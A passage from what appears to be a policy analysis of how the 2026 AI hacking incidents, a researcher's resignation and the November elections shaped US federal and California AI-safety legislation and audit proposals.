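Congress responded faster to the hacking incidents than it had to three years of testimony. The kill-switch bill was one response, and Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced another bill, on controlling AI agents. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and planned an investigation. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations pointed to the summer's incidents and to whistleblowers when they asked the Senate for binding standards and compulsory independent audits.

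Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. People with knowledge of the talks between Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune said his resignation was the main reason for their bill, according to LaCasse. Coxon was not a famous scientist or a former official, but leaving his job may have made him more believable, since nobody could easily accuse him of promoting his employer's product. The incidents had also given senators a recent example of AI causing harm, so it is impossible to know what his warning would have achieved without them.

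The senators discussed giving the commerce secretary the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and to send government auditors to test their products (Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026)). That was close to what Inglesby had requested in 2023. But Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI, and the Senate left for its pre-election break without acting.

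In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess advanced models, and another that sets up a register of AI auditors. State legislators were already arguing about AI safety before the attack, so the incidents don't fully explain the new laws.

Events also influence which experts politicians want to hear. Sanders invited three people known for their work on AI to a closed briefing that month: the scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Biosecurity specialists had benefited in the same way after the anthrax letters of 2001.

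The specialists' main success did not depend on a comparable shock. Hopkins lists biosecurity incidents among the reasons screening gained momentum, but no AI-assisted biological attack had occurred. The White House tightened its policy after years of technical work by specialists and suppliers. Events seem to do more than experts to get legislators to propose something quickly, while experts seem to matter more in turning a proposal into rules an agency can apply. A handful of cases from one year can't show that this is a general pattern.

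The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Members of both parties formed a House caucus on AI safety, which plans to advise Congress whenever an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill that she and the Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced in July, under which the government would license outside assessors of AI companies.

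Cruz, who had attacked RAND's part in Biden's order two years earlier, told WFTV that he hoped the parties would find common ground on "catastrophic risk" (*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Trump could still veto whatever they agreed on, but Sanders told McQue (2026) that Trump might be persuadable because "he changes his mind every day" (*Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).
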